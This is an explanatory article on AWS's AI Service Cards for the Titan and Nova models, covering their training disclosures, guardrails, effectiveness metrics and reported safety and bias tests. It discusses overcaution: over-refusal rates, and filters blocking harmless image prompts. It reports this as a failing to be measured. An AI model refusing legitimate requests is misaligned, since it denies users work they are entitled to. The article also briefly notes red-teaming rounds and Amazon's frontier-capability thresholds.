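# AWS AI Service Cards for Amazon's Titan and Nova Models

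## What a service card is and which Titan and Nova models have one

An AWS AI Service Card is a public document in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains what one of its AI services is for, how Amazon designed and tested it, and where it fails. The first cards covered narrow tools such as face matching. Since late 2023, AWS has also written them for Amazon's own generative models, first the Titan family and then the Nova family.

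Titan and Nova are foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and customers adapt to many tasks. Customers use them mainly through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that hosts models from Amazon and other companies. The customer sends a prompt, which for some models may include images or video, and gets back an output. AWS calls a text output a completion.

Other developers publish documents with similar names. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, test results and limits. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, publish system cards, which are longer reports on the risks and safety tests of a released model. AWS also uses "model card" for both a SageMaker tool that customers use to document their own machine-learning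 projects and a specification sheet in the Bedrock documentation. The specification sheet lists context sizes and regions, and links to the service card for information on development and performance.

AWS (2022) launched the service cards on November 30, 2022. The first three covered face matching in Amazon Rekognition, the AnalyzeID feature of Amazon Textract, which reads identity documents, and batch transcription of US English in Amazon Transcribe. They were meant to give customers "a single place to find information" on uses, limits, design choices and good practice in deployment. VentureBeat's *AWS AI Service Cards signal Amazon's responsible AI catch-up* reports that in 2019 Amazon contested a study that found its technology struggled to identify the gender of people with darker skin, and that in 2020 it suspended police use of its facial recognition.

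All three subjects were finished services, and AWS continued to describe whole services when it moved on to generative models. It had good reason to, because customers reach a Bedrock model only through runtime filters, which can block a prompt or an output, and the same model would behave differently behind different filters. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), the card for a recent text-output model, covers only use through Bedrock. It says that parts of the card do not apply to versions that customers have customized in SageMaker AI or to the models on Amazon's public trial site.

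### The generative cards by date

- November 29, 2023: Titan Text. AWS announced this card at its re:Invent conference, in AWS's *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation*, together with four cards for non-Titan services. A user's post, community.aws' *AWS AI Service Cards* (2023), fixes the day. AWS (2023) made Titan Text Lite and Titan Text Express generally available on the same date, so those two were the card's first subjects.
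- May 7, 2024: Titan Text Premier, the most capable and most expensive of the Titan text models.
- December 2024: a batch of five. AWS announced a joint card for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, and one each for Nova Canvas (images), Nova Reel (video), Titan Image Generator and Titan Text Embeddings, which turns text into numbers for search. AWS's *Titan Image Generator* (2024) covers the second version of that model, as of December 3.
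- July 16, 2025: a revised Nova Reel card. AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025) covers version 1.0, which makes videos of up to six seconds, and version 1.1, which goes up to two minutes.
- October 28, 2025: Nova Multimodal Embeddings, which does for images, video and audio what the Titan embeddings model does for text.
- December 2, 2025: Nova 2 Lite. AWS (2025) also has a card of this date for Nova Act, its service for building agents.

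Two more models belong on the list, but without a firm date. The Bedrock documentation links to a service card for Nova 2 Sonic, a speech model. Nova Premier, the largest of the first Nova generation, seems to share the joint card with Micro, Lite and Pro, but the only source for this is a personal exam-preparation blog, Barking Iguana's *Flash Card*.

It is not clear whether AWS has issued any card in 2026. A card would be an awkward fit for Amazon's newest model, Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on December 1 with open weights. Anyone can download Ergo and run it on their own hardware, so a card about a service with AWS's filters would describe at most one of the ways people use it.

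Several of the models with cards are no longer on sale. By April 2026, Titan Text Lite, Express and Premier were no longer on AWS's *Amazon*, the Bedrock list of the company's own models. According to the November 2026 version of AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Nova Canvas and both versions of Nova Reel ended on September 30. An earlier version of the schedule, AWS's *Model lifecycle*, listed end dates of June 30 for Titan Image Generator and September 14 for Nova Premier. The November version doesn't list Nova Premier among the models that have retired or are due to retire. AWS may have postponed or cancelled its retirement, or may simply have left it out. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* relayed a July report that Amazon was cutting back work on several Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a new frontier effort.

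AWS's *Nova Pro* still listed the model as active in August 2026. Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic and the Titan and Nova embeddings models are presumably still available, since they were on the April list and are not in the November retirement tables.

### The template

In 2022, AWS described a card as having four parts: basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design, and advice on deployment. The generative cards keep that order. Each opens with the same notice that customers should test the service on their own content, and with a line giving the release and date the card applies to. An overview then introduces the model and defines what counts as a good result.

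The part on intended uses lists the model's capabilities, works through one business case, and ends with limitations under short headings such as languages, unsupported tasks and human interactions. The design part is the longest, taking up seven pages in AWS's *Amazon Titan Text Premier* (2025), a copy of the May 2024 card, compared with five for uses and limitations and two for deployment. The design part begins with machine learning (how the model produces its output), controllability (how AWS can steer the model's behavior), performance expectations and test method. It then covers the properties that AWS groups under "responsible AI," including safety, fairness, veracity, robustness, explainability, privacy and security. The card ends with deployment advice, further reading and a glossary.

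AWS expanded this template slightly for generative models. Its 2022 list of responsible-AI dimensions did not include safety, veracity or controllability, but all three were on the list by the time of the Titan Text card in 2023. A transcription service can get a word wrong, but it is less likely than a generative model to invent a fact or give dangerous instructions.

### Effectiveness

AWS's measure of quality throughout the cards is "effectiveness." In the Titan Text Premier card the thing under judgment is a pair, one prompt with its completion. The pair is effective if a skilled human evaluator decides that the completion

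1. is appropriately written,
2. does what the prompt asked, or what the setting (a chat, for instance) implied, and
3. meets the evaluator's own standards of safety, fairness and whatever else the evaluator values.

Overall effectiveness, for one model and one use, is then a simple proportion:

overall effectiveness = test prompts with an effective completion ÷ all test prompts

A retailer that tries 500 product prompts and accepts 460 of the completions has measured an acceptance rate of 92%. The difficulty is in deciding which completions to accept. AWS acknowledges that for open-ended prompts, such as a request for an excellent short story, skilled evaluators may never agree. Titan does not return a confidence score, so the customer has to judge each completion or choose a passing score on an automated test.

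By this definition, effectiveness depends on the prompts and standards used as well as the model, and AWS concludes that customers must measure it themselves. AWS gives three reasons in the Premier card. The customer knows best which prompts represent the intended use. Properties like safety depend on both the model and the evaluation dataset. Different models may also respond differently to the same prompt, so a customer may have to adjust the prompt or the scoring for each model.

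The second reason matters most for interpreting the safety scores AWS publishes, because it implies that a score on Amazon's test set may not carry over to a customer's traffic. AWS gives only the other two reasons in the later cards for Nova Reel, Nova Multimodal Embeddings and Nova 2 Lite. The omitted reason applies to those models as much as to Titan, and AWS still urges customers in the later cards to test on their own data.

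AWS uses a distinction from older machine learning to explain what makes a prompt set representative. Intrinsic variation is variation in the input that a model should respond to, such as the difference between "Did the cat jump?" and "Did the dog jump?" Confounding variation is variation it should ignore, such as whether a question about the same animal calls it "my graceful feline friend" or "my cat." AWS's *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) gives a visual example, in which the model may place a picture of a lion on a savanna too close to a picture of an elephant because it has taken the grass into account along with the animal.

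Two customers with the same purpose can face different mixtures of the two. AWS gives the example of two applications that email the key points of a meeting. One summarizes an automatic transcript, which contains transcription errors and stray talk. The other summarizes notes typed by the participants, which contain typing errors and contradictions between their accounts. Even if both customers deploy the model perfectly, AWS expects their rates of invented content, omission and toxicity to differ.

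### The trash-bag example

The Titan Text Premier card uses an online product catalog as its business case. Suppliers submit lists of product features, and the catalog's operator uses the model to turn each list into a paragraph, then publishes the result. The operator and suppliers use shoppers' purchases, returns and reviews to improve the products and descriptions. AWS ranks the possible errors by how much they harm readers, with wrong facts as the worst, followed by toxic or inappropriate language, missing key facts and poor writing.

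The sample prompt contains a request for a short description of Amazon Basics trash bags and a list of their features, including 13-gallon capacity, a count of 120, white unscented plastic, dimensions of 24 by 27 3/8 inches, 0.9 mil thickness and a red drawstring. The completion puts these into three sentences. AWS checks it against the four error types and finds no contradicted facts, no toxic language, all key product information and coherent writing. The customer's next steps are to choose a measure of effectiveness that reflects how serious each error is, run a larger test, and have several people judge each completion.

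This is a clear and useful demonstration of method, but the check is a bit generous. AWS has just explained that catalog readers want unembellished descriptions, yet the completion opens by calling the bags "a great option," which none of the four criteria would catch.

AWS reused the example nineteen months later in the Nova 2 Lite card, with the same prompt and the same completion of about fifty words, word for word. The Premier card attributes the completion to Titan Text Express, which is not the model that card covers, while the later card attributes it to Nova 2 Lite. It is far more likely that someone copied the old text and changed the model name than that two models produced the same three sentences, so the completion is not evidence of how Nova 2 Lite writes.

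A more damaging case of reuse is in the overview of the Nova 2 Lite card, where the four catalog criteria have become the general definition of "effective," including the requirement of "all key product information present." Nova 2 Lite also accepts images and video, and AWS offers it for analyzing large codebases and 90-minute recordings, which usually involve no product. The definition also omits the earlier requirement that the completion follow the prompt's instructions. Read literally, a well-organized and accurate summary would count as effective even if the user had asked for a translation. The sentence after the definition, on what to do "after continued experimentation," also appears after the trash-bag completion, which suggests that an editor pasted the end of the example into the overview. AWS did fit the definition to the product in the Nova Reel card, where an effective video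 of a kitchen may show a refrigerator but not a tiger.

The Premier card also contains errors. The sentence that identifies its subject refers to "the release of Titan Image Generator," a different model. Further down, parts of sentences are swapped among three paragraphs on limitations. The advice for customers who use the model in consequential decisions breaks off after "human oversight" and runs into a question about the speed limit in San Mateo. The rest of that advice, on testing and other safeguards, appears under the heading on context size. The copyright line is from 2025, so these errors were still there months after the card's date.

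Card text also appears outside AWS's documentation. Amazon's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme in which AI developers describe how they manage risk, repeats the cards' paragraph on test methods, including the words "In this service card."

AWS evidently builds new cards from old ones, which is sensible for a standard document, but it has not checked the copied text carefully enough. A customer therefore cannot assume that a general statement in a card was written with that card's model in mind. The errors are not evidence that AWS skipped a test or misreported a score. The catalog case was only an illustration, and Nova 2 Lite may well describe trash bags competently.

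## What the cards say about training, design and limits

### The training data

In the Titan Text Premier card, AWS lists four kinds of pre-training data: licensed data, proprietary data, open source datasets and "publicly available data where appropriate." The same list appears word for word in AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025), a copy of the December 2024 card, and AWS used it again a year later for Nova 2 Lite. The first model writes text, the second generates images, and the third reads text, images and video, so their training data must have differed a great deal, but the cards give almost no idea how. In them, AWS names no datasets, publishers or websites, gives no amounts or proportions, and doesn't define "where appropriate."

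The image card adds that, before pre-training, AWS removes duplicate pairs, low-quality images and images that break its internal design policies. The card doesn't give the share removed.

The list is probably incomplete too. In its company-wide *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, AWS also lists synthetic data and explains that "publicly available" content includes pages crawled from the web. It acknowledges that its datasets may contain rights-protected material and personal information. It gives their size as "thousands to trillions of data points," a range that spans a factor of a billion. Because the statement covers all of AWS's generative services, a reader can't tell which parts apply to Titan or Nova.

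Amazon gives a few more details elsewhere. In its notes for website owners, it says it may train AI models on content collected by one of its crawlers, Amazonbot, while another, Amzn-SearchBot, does not crawl for that purpose. Owners cannot tell from these notes whether Nova's training data already includes their sites. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, which records the company's answers to a disclosure survey, Amazon mentions a licensing agreement with the New York Times that covers training Amazon's own foundation models.

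Child safety, like copyright, is a reason to care where training data comes from. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of pieces of suspected abuse content in 2025, found in data it had gathered to improve its AI models. Amazon removed the material before training, which is evidence that its curation has some effect. But child safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them where the material came from, which could make it harder to find the perpetrators and protect the victims.

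### How Amazon trains the models

Pre-training teaches a text model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. AWS lists two steps after pre-training for Titan Text Premier and Nova 2 Lite.

- Supervised fine-tuning uses example prompts paired with good completions. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) so that it becomes more likely to produce completions like those.
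- Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgments of the model's own output. Typically, people choose the better of two completions, the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict their choices, and further training pushes the main model toward completions that the reward model scores highly.

The first method, supervised fine-tuning, needs someone to write a good answer, while the second only needs someone to recognize one. The Titan Image Generator card lists only supervised fine-tuning. AWS doesn't explain the difference, but the sentence is otherwise nearly identical to the one in the text cards, so AWS probably removed the second method deliberately because it hadn't used that method on the image model.

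Amazon's first technical report on the Nova models, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025), gives more detail than the cards. It says that Amazon pre-trained Nova Micro, Lite and Pro on multilingual and multimodal data, applied supervised fine-tuning, and trained a reward model on human preferences. Amazon then used two methods to train the models on those preferences. Proximal policy optimization adjusts a model in small, limited steps to raise the score the reward model gives its answers, while direct preference optimization trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Amazon also built a reward model specifically for its responsible-AI goals and turned failures found in testing into examples for later rounds of training.

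The pre-training data covered more than 200 languages, with emphasis on 15. But its sources are described only as the same four kinds listed in the cards, again without names or amounts.

Amazon trained the models on its own Trainium1 chips and on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and ran parallel trainings on both makes to check that the resulting models performed equally well. Amazon reports that the Trainium1 clusters took 6.5 minutes on average to recover from an interruption, and that "goodput," roughly the share of cluster time spent on productive training, reached weekly averages of up to 97%. These figures aren't enough to estimate training compute, because Amazon doesn't give the number of chips, the hours they ran or their effective speed.

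Neither the cards nor the technical reports give the size of any model or the number of tokens in its training data. The cards give only a relative size, ranking Titan Text Lite as the most compact model in its family. So outsiders can't tell from Amazon's documents whether a Nova model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

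The second report, *Amazon Nova 2*, is less informative than the first. It covers benchmarks and safety tests for Nova 2 Lite and related models but omits training data, training stages and chips, so the only account of how Amazon trained Nova 2 Lite is the short passage in its service card. Some of the first report may still apply. For example, AWS says it optimized Nova 2 Lite for the same 15 languages that Amazon emphasized in 2024.

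### What happens to a request

AWS is clearer about what happens after training. In the Titan Text Premier and Nova 2 Lite cards, a request goes through six steps:

1. The service receives the customer's prompt.
2. A filter checks the prompt against AWS's safety, security and other design goals.
3. If the customer has asked for it, the service adds material to the prompt, such as passages from a knowledge base or, for Nova 2 Lite, results from a web search.
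4. The model generates a completion, one token at a time.
5. A second filter checks the completion.
6. The service returns the final completion.

Titan Image Generator works in five steps because it adds nothing to the prompt. If either filter is triggered, the customer gets an error message instead of an image.

Amazon describes separate moderation models for input and output in the first Nova generation, which let it respond faster to new threats or to gaps in the main model's training. The Nova 2 Lite card says that "the model" filters the prompt, which suggests a single system. That wording is misleading for at least the first generation. Separate moderation models are a sensible design, but they also mean that the service's behavior can change while the main model stays the same.

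It also affects how to read the safety scores in the cards. When a test runs through the whole service, a harmful prompt produces a harmful output only if all three barriers fail:

share of harmful outputs = input filter's miss rate × model's failure rate × output filter's miss rate

Suppose the input filter misses 20% of harmful prompts, the model responds harmfully to 10% of the prompts that get through, and the output filter misses half of those harmful responses. Then 1% of the harmful prompts produce harmful output. The score would also be 1% if the model failed twice as often but the output filter missed only a quarter of the harmful responses. The difference would matter a lot to anyone running the model without the filters. AWS credits one of Nova 2 Lite's results to its "end-to-end guardrails," which makes clear that the result reflects both the model and the filters. For several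 other tests, it doesn't say whether the filters were on.

Customers can't configure or turn off the filters on Titan Image Generator, but Nova is more flexible. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that customers with an approved business need could adjust moderation for Nova Lite and Nova Pro in four areas: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed. The safety results that AWS published for the standard service may not apply if a customer loosens the other settings.

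### Stated limits

The Titan Text Premier card is most useful when it shows the model's mistakes. In one example, Titan Text may answer "eight" when asked how many integers are bigger than -1 and smaller than -10, which AWS calls "confident and grammatical, but incorrect." The right answer is zero, because no number meets both conditions. There are eight integers between -10 and -1, so the model seems to have answered that question instead.

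In another example, AWS made up a name and asked, "Who is Nellan Mollan?" Titan Text may reply that Nellan Mollan is a Swedish artist and designer with an innovative approach to fashion and textiles. AWS explains that the model stores probabilities about which token follows which, not documents it can look things up in. Supplying documents with the prompt can help, but AWS warns that errors are still possible.

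AWS kept this explanation in the Nova 2 Lite card but dropped the examples of wrong answers, leaving only general warnings about inaccurate content and unwarranted confidence. Nova 2 Lite presumably makes fewer mistakes than Titan did, but customers would learn more if the card showed some of the ones it still makes.

AWS did not design either text model to give opinions or professional advice on medicine, law or finance. This is guidance for customers, and AWS doesn't claim in either card that the model will refuse a medical question. Customers who need refusals have to test for them or add a filter.

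Titan Text Premier was trained on multilingual text and will translate if asked, but AWS intends its safety features for English only. Nova 2 Lite supports more than 200 languages, but AWS intends its guardrails only for the 15 optimized ones. Customers can't count on the guardrails in the other 185 or more languages, and AWS advises them to check those completions carefully.

Titan Image Generator accepts only English prompts, and its other limits are mostly visual. It learned from pictures and captions and has no explicit model of body parts, three-dimensional shapes or the physics of light. Noses, fingers and toes may therefore come out too large, and lettering of more than a few words is usually illegible. A request for a red sports car may produce a close-up of a wheel. AWS points out distorted legs on the armchair and table in its own worked example, a living room for a home designer.

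### Knowledge cutoffs and hidden reasoning

A knowledge cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends. AWS declines to define one for Titan Text because, it says, the training data doesn't cover every subject or period and a language model is not a knowledge base. AWS has a point, since a cutoff date could lead customers to assume that the model knows everything before it. But the date would also tell them which events the model can't have learned about.

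The Nova 2 Lite card has a section headed "Knowledge Cutoff Date" that doesn't give a date. AWS could easily have included it, since *Nova 2 Lite*, a page in its Bedrock documentation, gives the cutoff as October 2025, two months before the model's launch.

Nova 2 Lite can also reason at length before it answers, at a low, medium or high setting. Customers see only the word "redacted" in place of this reasoning, but pay for it at the same rate as the answer. AWS justifies the charge by pointing to better results. To confirm that the feature is working, it tells customers to look for the redacted blocks and for improved quality on complex tasks. It also advises customers to consider carefully that the reasoning is hidden if they need to see it for debugging or auditing.

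That warning is fair, but AWS somewhat undercuts it later in the card by recommending that customers who want to understand the model's steps ask it to write them out, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The explanation in the completion is new text that customers can't check against the reasoning AWS has hidden, so it is a poor substitute for an auditor who needs that reasoning.

### The EU training-data summary

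European law now requires more information about training data than the cards contain. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets the format. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summary is meant to let people exercise their rights, particularly over copyright and personal data.

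The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from August 2, 2026. According to *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, a provider must publish the summary by the time it places the model on the EU market, on its website and wherever it publicly distributes the model.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. At first it found none from Amazon, and its undated entry *Amazon Nova 2* records no summary and no scores. The lab later found one through the service card and assessed it on August 4, 2026, in *Nova 2 Lite* (2026). Amazon had last updated that summary on July 27, six days before enforcement began and almost eight months after the model's launch. The summary was late if it had no earlier version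 and AWS offered Nova 2 Lite in the EU from the start.

Amazon was not alone in this. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without a meaningful summary.

The lab gave Amazon's summary 71.93% for transparency and 62.3% for usefulness, a C+ on each. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Methodology*, treat a summary as transparent if its information is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and as useful if it lets people understand the training and act where necessary. The percentages therefore grade a document and are not estimates of how much of its data Amazon has revealed. The scores vary widely by section:

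| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 88.46 | 84.21 |
| General information | 82.19 | 100 |
| Public datasets | 51.46 | 44.44 |
| Private datasets | 78.23 | 100 |
| Scraped and crawled data | 76.76 | 39.76 |
| User data | 45.45 | 50 |
| Synthetic and other data | 78.18 | 58.62 |
| Data processing | 80 | 78.57 |
| Overall | 71.93 | 62.3 |

The summary's main addition to the service card is a wider range of subjects. It has sections on scraped pages, user data, synthetic data and data processing, none of which the card's training passage mentions by name. The lab's assessment consists of scores and complaints, so it shows how well Amazon covered each subject but doesn't repeat what Amazon disclosed.

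AI Accountability Lab's main complaints are that Amazon does not list the large public datasets it used and that its descriptions of the data are too general for the template. The lab also rated the gaps on user data, synthetic data and data processing as severe. Data processing scored 16.67% for completeness, despite its respectable overall marks. Private datasets received a perfect score for usefulness, but this is less impressive than it looks because the template asks for less detail on licensed data.

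AWS states in the service card that it does not train its models on what customers send or receive through Bedrock. It does not say there whether the same is true of data from Amazon's many other services, including its shop and voice assistant. The summary's user-data section should have explained this, but the lab gave that section zero for both clarity and comprehension.

Some of these faults are industry-wide. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published three days after the Nova assessment, reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Average grades were around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, so Amazon did somewhat better than most.

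It also compares well with its larger rivals. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an overview of the lab's grades, gives the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries at best a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. But the small developer Pleias gets an A+ on both, so a much fuller summary is possible. The lab separately lists 46 models for which it believes the law requires a summary but could not find one, including Amazon's speech model, Nova 2 Sonic.

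## What safety and fairness tests the cards report

AWS usually reports a safety test as one percentage on one dataset that Amazon owns and has not published, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The table lists the main safety and bias results, with percentages converted into numbers of failures where AWS gives the size of the test set.

| Card | Test | Dataset | Result | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
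| Titan Text Premier (May 2024) | Harmful responses | Proprietary, unknown size | 0.68% | Unknown |
| | Harmless prompts declined | Proprietary, unknown size | 2.1% | Unknown |
| | Toxicity | CivilComments, public | 72% accuracy | Unknown |
| | Bias | BBQ, public | 91% accuracy, 4.6% bias score | Unknown |
| Titan Image Generator (December 2024) | Harmful prompts blocked | Proprietary, unknown size | 90% | Unknown |
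| | Harmless prompts passed | 100,000 MS-COCO captions, public | 91.6% | About 8,400 |
| Nova models, including Premier (2025) | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Proprietary, 2,400 prompts | Over 90% | Fewer than 240 |
| Nova Reel 1.1 (July 2025) | Harmful prompts blocked | Proprietary, 1,300 prompts | 96.4% | About 47 |
| | Toxic content blocked | Proprietary, 3,400 prompts | 95.8% | About 143 |
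| | Harmless prompts passed | Proprietary, unknown size | 92.1% | Unknown |
| Nova 2 Lite (December 2025) | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Proprietary, 6,400 prompts | Over 98% | Fewer than 128 |
| | Safe responses to toxic prompts | Proprietary, 8,500 prompts | Over 95% | Fewer than 425 |
| | Safe responses to bias prompts | Proprietary, 1,400 prompts | 95.8% | About 59 |

The Nova Premier figure comes from Amazon's answers to Stanford CRFM's disclosure survey, which cite the model's card. It is an average across Nova models, so Premier's own rate could be higher or lower.

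The results in the table don't show whether Amazon's models became more or less safe, because the prompts differ from test to test and AWS gives no evidence that they are equally hard. Scores rose from 90% for the earlier Nova models to 98% for Nova 2 Lite, but Titan Text Premier gave harmful responses only 0.68% of the time in 2024, while Nova 2 Lite may fail on almost 2% of prompts. The Titan test also mixed harmless prompts with adversarial ones, which try to draw out harmful content. If half the prompts were harmless and drew no harmful responses, and AWS divided by the whole set, the rate on the adversarial half would be 1.36%.

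### Titan Text Premier

The Titan Text Premier card reports both the rate of harmful responses and the rate of over-refusal (declining or blocking a harmless request). The two rates are much more informative together, because a model that declined every request would never produce anything harmful but would be useless.

The toxicity result is harder to interpret because AWS doesn't explain what counts as a correct answer. The test uses CivilComments, a public collection of English comments that people have sorted into categories such as threats and insults. Presumably the model had to judge whether each comment was toxic, which would test how well it recognizes toxic text rather than how often it writes any. Titan was wrong more than a quarter of the time on this test, although AWS says it "performs well" on common types of toxicity.

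BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, is a public set of questions about people that covers nine attributes, including age, race and religion. Some questions are deliberately ambiguous. The text might mention a boy and a girl and ask who is bad at math, without giving any information about their math. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score runs from -100% to 100%, with zero as neutral, and the usual formula for ambiguous questions is:

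bias score = share of questions where the model picks a person × (2 × share of those picks that fit the stereotype − 1)

A score can therefore be low because the model rarely guesses or because its guesses fit the stereotype about as often as they go against it. AWS gives one accuracy figure for the whole benchmark, 91%. If accuracy on the ambiguous questions was also 91%, Titan Text Premier picked a person in 9% of them, and its score of 4.6% means that about three quarters of those picks fit the stereotype. In that case, the score is low because the model rarely guessed.

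AWS makes a mistake in explaining the score. It correctly says that answering "girl" to "who is bad at math?" pushes the score toward 100%, but it also says that answering "boy" to "who is good at math?" pushes it toward -100%. Both answers express the same stereotype, so both should push the score up.

### Titan Image Generator

Customers had complained that the first version of Titan Image Generator blocked harmless prompts. In response, AWS added to the training data for the second version and published both versions' pass rates, the share of prompts not blocked. On 100,000 captions from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday pictures, the pass rate rose from 86.5% to 91.6%. On Amazon's own set of common nouns and short phrases, it rose from 76.7% to 91.5%. Because AWS ran both versions on the same prompts, the comparison is evidence of improvement and the best use of numbers in any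 of the cards.

The toxicity result in the same card is the worst. AWS writes that the guardrails "accurately block 96.7% of toxic content in the dataset with 78.9% recall." It then defines the two measures, which amount to:

recall = toxic prompts blocked ÷ all toxic prompts

accuracy = (toxic prompts blocked + harmless prompts passed) ÷ all prompts

By these definitions, recall is the share of toxic prompts blocked, which is 78.9%. The 96.7% must then be accuracy, because that is the only other measure AWS defines.

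The figures also limit how much of the dataset can be toxic. Suppose that both come from the same test of about 2,000 prompts. An accuracy of 96.7% leaves errors on 3.3% of prompts, or 66. The filters missed 21.1% of the toxic prompts, and these misses can't outnumber the errors:

0.211 × toxic share ≤ 0.033

toxic share ≤ 0.033 ÷ 0.211 ≈ 0.156

At most about 16% of the prompts, or 313, could have been toxic, although AWS calls the set a toxic dataset. A filter that blocked nothing would have been at least 84% accurate. If AWS took the two figures from different test sets, this calculation doesn't apply, but the sentence is still wrong by AWS's own definitions. Recall is the more useful figure for customers who worry about toxic images. It shows that the filters missed about one toxic prompt in five.

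AWS is more forthcoming about gender. When prompts for retail products called for a face and didn't specify a gender, the model drew women 52% of the time and men 48%. AWS also asked for people in 14 occupations. The gender disparity was under 5% for nine of them. The largest gap was for housekeepers, who were 99% female, and AWS doesn't name the other four occupations with larger disparities. The retail test alone would not have shown these gaps.

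Another test used prompts for images of people with various combinations of age, gender and skin color. Filters blocked 8% of these harmless prompts. AWS adds that "92% of the prompts with a corresponding generated image yielded effective results." This could mean that every generated image was acceptable, or that 92% of them were, in which case about 85% of all prompts succeeded.

### What AWS stopped reporting

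The Nova 2 Lite card has some advantages over the Titan Text Premier card. AWS gives the size of each test set, and its safety testing now covers images and several languages. But much of what it reported in 2024 has disappeared:

| Measure | Titan Text Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | 2.1% | No figure |
| Public fairness benchmark | BBQ | None |
| General knowledge | 90% on BoolQ, about 16,000 yes/no questions | No figure |
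| Answers based on retrieved documents | 85% correct, 94% faithful to the documents | No figure |
| Robustness | 0.80 and 0.96 on two public datasets | Definition only |

For robustness, AWS counts a model as correct on a prompt only if it also answers correctly after every small rewording that keeps the meaning. AWS repeats this strict definition almost word for word in the Nova 2 Lite card but leaves out the scores.

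Some of the results missing from the cards are in Amazon's Nova 2 technical report. It includes many capability results, such as 80.9% for Nova 2 Lite on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but no over-refusal rates or safety scores. Amazon mentions "strong performance" on internal and public safety benchmarks without giving numbers. The only figures in the part on safety are for how well the models classify other people's unsafe content, which Amazon describes as not directly related to model safety.

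The missing over-refusal rate matters most. Without it, a customer can't tell whether Nova 2 Lite reached 98% by recognizing harmful prompts or by refusing too many prompts in general. AWS probably has the figure, because it lists "WILDCHAT non-toxic" among its external benchmarks, and the obvious use for non-toxic prompts is to check whether the model answers them. AWS also published a pass rate for harmless prompts in the Nova Reel card five months earlier.

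### Why AWS publishes so little

In the Titan Text Premier card, AWS presents its results as illustrations of its methods and tells customers to run their own tests, because no single dataset gives a complete picture. Datasets differ in their intended use, the variation they contain and the quality of their labels. AWS also warns that public benchmarks may not match a customer's needs and can penalize a model for how it formats an answer. By the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS was promising "an overview of our methodology" instead of example results.

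The reasons are sound, but if no single dataset is enough, AWS should publish results from more than one. In the Nova 2 Lite card, AWS says it tested for harmful responses on "several proprietary datasets," but it reports results for only one. It doesn't explain how it chose that one or break the result down by type of harm. If 200 of the 6,400 prompts were about self-harm, the model could have failed on more than half of them and still scored over 98%.

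Customer testing can't fill this gap, because serious failures are rare and customers have fewer test prompts than Amazon. A customer who tries 300 harmful prompts and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Few customers have thousands of adversarial prompts in several languages, and fewer still can judge an answer about nerve agents, whereas Amazon has both the prompts and the expertise.

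A better argument for secrecy, which AWS doesn't make in these cards, is that once prompts are public, developers can train on them and attackers can learn from them. This would justify withholding the prompts, but not the over-refusal rate or a score for each type of harm.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. For Titan Text Premier, AWS says that each round of red-teaming and fixes reduced "highly undesired completions" by 3.5% on average. If this is a relative reduction, ten rounds would remove about 30% of them. AWS gives neither the number of rounds nor the starting rate, so customers can't work out how many were left. For Titan Image Generator, AWS says that one round improved the blocking of harmful images by 8% over the first version, but it again gives no starting rate.

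The Nova Reel and Nova 2 Lite cards give no such figures, but describe a network of outside firms and academics. The Nova 2 report names several firms, including ActiveFence and Innodata for red-teaming and Gray Swan for testing the guardrails, but doesn't include their findings. Customers can at least ask these firms about their methods.

### The CBRN sentence

AWS says it sees "no indications" that Titan Text Premier, Titan Image Generator, Nova Reel or Nova 2 Lite increases access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, compared with internet searches, science articles and paid experts. It cites no test or score for this claim in any of the four cards. The wording is also almost the same in each card, which is a reason to doubt the claim, because an image generator and a model that reads 400-page documents pose very different risks.

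Amazon has done much more work on this than the cards suggest. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, a 2025 policy for its most capable models, Amazon sets three "critical capability thresholds":

- CBRN weapons: the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, beyond what public research and tools allow.
- Offensive cyber operations: the model would enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
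- Automated AI research and development: the model could replace human researchers and fully automate work on models that pose severe risks.

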